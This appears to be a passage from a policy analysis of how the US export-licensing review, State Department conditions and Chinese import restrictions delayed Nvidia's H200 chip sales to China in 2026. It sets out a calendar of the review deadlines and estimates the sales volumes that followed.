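Meeks will chair the committee in the new Congress and has promised to continue its investigation of Nvidia, according to ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026). He voted for Mast's bill but wished it had banned H200 sales to China outright, as a bill he introduced in December 2025 would have.

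## How long the review delayed the licenses and what held up deliveries

Nvidia received its first H200 license in February 2026 but shipped no chips under the new policy until May at the earliest. To get a license, it needed US officials to agree on terms it would accept, and the State Department could hold up that agreement. To deliver the chips, Nvidia also needed orders from Chinese buyers, enough chips to fill those orders, and import permission from Beijing, over which the State Department had no say.

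### A calendar for the ByteDance application

Nvidia's application to sell H200s to ByteDance is dated December 9, 2025, the day after Trump's announcement. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) registered it that day, the agency had until March 9, 2026 to resolve it or refer it to the president. The table gives the number of days since registration.

| Day | Date | Deadline | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
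| 0 | December 9 | | Date of the application |
| 9 | December 18 | BIS refers the application | Reuters reports that BIS has sent H200 applications to the departments |
| 37 | January 15 | | The new licensing rule takes effect |
| 39 | January 17 | The departments make their recommendations | |
| 43 | About January 21 | | The government says it will approve the sale |
| 53 | January 31 | The Operating Committee's chair decides, if the departments disagree | |
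| 56 | February 3 | | The Financial Times reports State's push for stricter terms |
| 78 | February 25 | | Nvidia discloses its first H200 license |
| 90 | March 9 | BIS resolves the application or refers it to the president | |

BIS appears to have met its first deadline. Reuters reported the referrals on December 18, the last day allowed, though ByteDance's application may not have been among them. State, Defense and Energy then had until January 17 to make their recommendations. About four days later, the government said it was ready to approve the sale. Unless someone had paused the review period, State had by then either made a recommendation or lost its right to object.

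State could still have been pressing for stricter terms on February 3 if it had recommended approval with conditions and officials were still arguing over the wording. There may also have been a formal dispute, in which case the chair of the Operating Committee would have had to decide by January 31, and February 3 would have fallen within State's five-day window to appeal. But no report mentions an appeal, and it would have been odd for the government to promise approval while the committee was still considering the case.

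When the Financial Times described the sales as on hold, the departments' 30-day period had ended 17 days earlier. BIS still had 34 days before its final deadline.

The final deadline may have been later than March 9, because the count stops while an applicant considers proposed conditions. If BIS stopped it on January 21 and restarted it on February 10, when Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the terms, the deadline would have moved to March 29. BIS could also have returned the application as incomplete once the new rule took effect. If Nvidia had resubmitted it on January 15, a new 90-day period would have run until April 15. The application's December date suggests that this did not happen.

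### When the first license came

Nvidia wrote in its annual report that the government had granted "a license" in February 2026. In its next quarterly report, Nvidia referred to "licenses" granted "beginning in February 2026", so the government had granted more by then. The company did not give the exact date of the first license or name the customers.

Since Nvidia disclosed the license on February 25, the government must have granted it between day 54 and day 78 of the ByteDance calendar. *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms for Its H200* (Tahir, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of February 10, day 63, that Nvidia had been resisting the Know Your Customer (KYC) condition and other terms. If ByteDance was one of the customers and those terms were still unsettled that day, its license would have taken 63 to 78 days.

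That wait was ordinary, close to the 76-day average for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025, even though the licensing policy changed partway through and officials were still negotiating the conditions.

Trump's public support for the sales probably sped up the review. The first license was also for "small amounts", which gave officials less to worry about than the 445,000 chips Nvidia wanted to sell to Tencent.

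Other licenses may have taken much longer. BIS had approved H200s for both ByteDance and Tencent by May 11. If the February license covered neither company, ByteDance could have waited as long as 153 days and Tencent, which applied ten days later, as long as 143.

David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified on February 24 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, Bloomberg Government reported. Firstpost covered the same hearing in *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026). Nvidia disclosed its first license the next day. This did not contradict his testimony, because a license only permits sales. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts that the company had approval for small amounts but had "yet to generate any revenue", according to *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*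 (Ma, 2026).

### The new rule and the talks over conditions

Much of the wait before January 15 occurred because there was no new rule yet. H200 applications faced a presumption of denial until that day, when the case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security had announced on January 13 took effect. State, Defense and Energy had therefore spent 28 of their 30 days reviewing applications under a policy the president had already promised to change. They could study the buyers and ask questions, but they had little reason to settle on conditions before they knew what the rule would require.

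Nvidia's December applications also predated the nine certifications in the rule, so the company had to supplement the applications or promise to do so before shipping. Commerce was responsible for the timing because BIS wrote the rule. State may have slowed the drafting, but no one has reported that it did.

Officials told Nvidia that they would approve the ByteDance sale only about six days after the rule took effect. Up to 35 more days passed before they issued the first license. During that period, the State Department was reportedly pressing for stricter terms, and Nvidia was refusing some of the terms it was offered.

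State delayed the first license by at most 39 days, since its review period ended on January 17 and Nvidia had a license by February 25 at the latest. The true figure is probably lower, because Nvidia's resistance took up part of that time.

The limit is looser for the later licenses. BIS had approved 21 applications by May 11, 114 days after January 17. Officials spent part of that time discussing how many chips each company could buy. No report shows how long State took over any of these applications or whether it proposed the quantity limits, so State could have caused much of the delay or almost none.

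### Licensed chips that did not ship

Nvidia shipped no Hopper data center chips to China in the quarter that ended on April 26, 2026. A year earlier, before the government required a license for the H20, such shipments had brought in $4.6 billion in a quarter, according to Nvidia.

Licenses increased much faster than deliveries. By May 11, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips and marked all of them as not shipped. In July, a subsidiary of the telecommunications company ZTE and two other Chinese firms also received permission to buy advanced chips, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

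On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun, but that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

In the longer version that Quaggin quotes, Kessler referred to "H200s and equivalents", which presumably includes AMD's MI325X. If so, AMD had also delivered few chips, even though it had licenses for 300,000. That suggests a cause that affected both companies, rather than one specific to Nvidia, such as its quarrel over KYC or its plans for H200 production.

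The first H200 shipments came at least two months and at most five and a half months after the first license. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States, have a laboratory test them, and then send them to China. Those steps could have taken several weeks, but they probably do not explain why Nvidia's exports were still trivial in mid-July, nearly five months after it disclosed the license.

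On August 21, James reported that China had approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licenses that it granted case by case. That seems to conflict with Kessler's statement that shipments had begun by mid-July. The early shipments may have gone to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system and which Quaggin's account of the testimony covered along with the mainland. Or they may have been the same deliveries, which became public only in August.

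### China's import restrictions

Chinese officials were restricting H200 purchases before the United States had licensed any. By mid-January they had asked companies to pause purchases while they considered requiring buyers of Nvidia chips to also buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips, according to reports in The Information that eNCA summarized. They had also told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for development labs or university research.

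Either policy could have kept sales small. Limiting purchases to laboratories and universities would have excluded most commercial data centers, which accounted for much of the demand. Requiring companies to buy Chinese chips in proportion to their H200 purchases would have tied H200 imports to the supply of those chips. If a company had to buy one Huawei chip for every H200 and could get only 20,000 from Huawei, it could import only 20,000 H200s, even if its US license allowed more.

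Beijing seemed to relent in late January, when it conditionally approved orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for 400,000 H200s, but the approvals did not lead to deliveries. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported on May 21 that Beijing had still not formally approved imports of the chip, although BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies.

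Lutnick had also blamed Beijing in April, but he had a reason to, since his department had approved the sales. Nvidia's reports to investors are better evidence. The company wrote in February that it did "not yet know whether any imports will be allowed into China", and it repeated this after the quarter that ended in April. In March, Nvidia was complaining to officials that strict American conditions would drive buyers away, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate China's role. It could also face lawsuits if it misled investors about why it had no sales.

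The timing of the sales also suggests that Beijing was the main obstacle. US companies had licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips by May 11, but deliveries stayed negligible for at least two more months. Nvidia's sales rose sharply in the quarter when China's import licenses became public. The United States may have raised its allowance over the same period, from the 75,000 chips per company in earlier reports to the figure of up to 100,000 that James gave, but this would not explain the increase because buyers had barely started to use the smaller allowance.

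### Hesitant buyers and limited supply

The State Department's push for stricter terms probably added to the uncertainty that kept Chinese companies from ordering in early February. A buyer that ordered too early might have committed money to chips it could not receive, or agreed to terms its own cloud customers would reject.

After the first license, Nvidia received orders from Chinese customers. Uncertainty about US policy may have continued to discourage companies without a license, but it is a weaker explanation for licensed companies, which knew what the United States allowed and were still waiting to learn what China would allow.

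A memory shortage could also have limited the licenses. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned Lutnick in January that a shortage of DRAM memory was an "immediate challenge" to the new policy, according to Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not cause a shortage in the United States, so Moolenaar expected tight supplies to reduce the number of licenses. BIS still approved nearly 880,000 chips within four months. Either exporters persuaded officials that they had enough supply, or officials did not apply the requirement strictly.

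Nvidia also had little reason to make many more H200s. It could sell its newer chips without a 25% tariff or a dispute over import permission. In its report for the quarter to July 26, Nvidia wrote that production shipments of Rubin had since begun, that it would sell Rubin alongside Blackwell, and that it faced "certain supply constraints". The H200 needs some of the same manufacturing capacity as Blackwell. Nvidia's lead times for some products had sometimes exceeded twelve months, so capacity it gave up in early 2026 might have been hard to recover later that year.

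Production probably limited how many H200s Nvidia could have sold over the whole year, but it does not explain why Nvidia sold almost none before August. The company was able to supply $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products for China in the following quarter, so it must have already had stock or production under way.

### The autumn sales

TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that the first H200s for China shipped in the quarter to July 26 and made up less than 1% of data center revenue. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that Kress said on an earnings call that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the following quarter, which ended October 25. The table compares those sales with Nvidia's total data center revenue and with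 what its forecasts had assumed.

| Quarter ending | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Total data center revenue | China's share | Sales assumed in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2026 | None | $75.2 billion | 0% | None |
| July 26, 2026 | Less than $0.9 billion | $89.0 billion | Less than 1% | None |
| October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | $107.6 billion | 2.2% | None |

Nvidia did not say how many chips the $2.4 billion represented. The orders that China approved in January implied a price of $30,000 to $40,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 80,000 chips, or 10% to 14% of the H200s that BIS had approved by May. The number of chips would be lower if the $2.4 billion included other equipment, such as complete servers.

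The 25% tariff on those sales would have been about $600 million if the chips' import value equaled their sale price. That is less than a tenth of the maximum IAPS had estimated.

The sales were important for China but a small part of Nvidia's revenue. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October 25, with no data center computing revenue from China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion. The unexpected Chinese sales made up almost a third of the amount by which Nvidia exceeded its forecast, but only 2% of its total revenue.

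Nvidia's filings also contain a larger figure for China, the revenue from customers headquartered there or in Hong Kong, which was $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 26, up from $4.6 billion in the previous quarter. This figure does not measure H200 sales, because it covers everything those customers bought, including products Nvidia shipped to other countries. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data center chips to China in the earlier quarter.

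### The end of shipments

Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China by November 17. Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that day that the company's forecast included no licensed Hopper sales there, and a Nvidia spokesman separately confirmed that it was no longer shipping H200s to China. The forecast alone would be weak evidence of a halt, because Nvidia had also assumed no licensed Hopper sales in August and then made $2.4 billion in such sales.

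The company gave only a general reason. Harvey Jones, its newly appointed chair, said the board recognized that national security concerns were reshaping Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle. Jones could have meant pressure from Washington, Beijing or both.

American pressure had grown after the report on New Matrix's empty office and Jensen Huang's resignation. Nvidia may have decided that sales amounting to 2% of its revenue were not worth the political trouble.

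China could also have ended the shipments without announcing a new restriction. If its import licenses covered only a limited number of chips, deliveries would have stopped once ByteDance and Tencent had received them. The strong sales in the previous quarter are consistent with this, since buyers might have used up their whole allowance at once.

The State Department's review in early 2026 does not explain the halt well, because by November the licenses were months old and Nvidia had already made large sales under them. The department could have pressed for a halt later, but there are no reports that it did.

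### How much each cause explains

The causes of the delay overlapped, so their durations do not add up to the total. The table gives separate estimates for the first license and for deliveries.

| Cause | Main period | Effect on the first license | Effect on deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the new rule | December 9 to January 15 | Most of the first 37 days | Little |
| State's push for stricter terms | Reported on February 3 | At most 39 days | Probably little |
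| Nvidia's resistance to the terms | Late January and February | Part of the same 39 days | Probably little |
| Buyers' uncertainty about US terms | Until the first licenses | None | Some, at first |
| China's import restrictions | January to August | None | The largest |
| Limited supply | Throughout 2026 | None apparent | Little at the volumes sold |

China's approval of deliveries to ByteDance became public on August 21, 255 days after the date on Nvidia's application. If the February license covered ByteDance, State could have accounted for at most 39 of those days, or 15%. If BIS did not approve the sale until May 11, the maximum would be 114 days, or 45%.

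Both percentages probably overstate State's effect on the deliveries. Beijing had still not formally approved H200 imports on May 21. If BIS had issued ByteDance's license in January, the company would still have needed Chinese permission and would most likely have waited until the summer to get it.

The best reason to think State mattered more is China's conditional approval of 400,000 chips in late January. If US licenses had been ready then, some buyers might have imported chips before Beijing changed its mind or tightened its industrial policy. But China's own conditions had reportedly kept those companies from ordering, so it is doubtful that a few weeks' delay lost Nvidia a large sale.

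State may have contributed indirectly to Beijing's refusal of imports, because a strict KYC condition would have given the US government information about Chinese cloud customers. However, Beijing was reluctant before State sought those terms. China had rejected the H20 in 2025, and by mid-January Chinese officials had asked companies to pause purchases, before Nvidia is known to have received the KYC draft.

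The State Department most clearly influenced the license terms, which could keep restricting Nvidia and its customers long after the review ended. But the American limits on quantity had little effect on total sales in 2026. BIS had approved 579,868 H200s by May, and by late October Nvidia had sold perhaps a fifth of that number at most.
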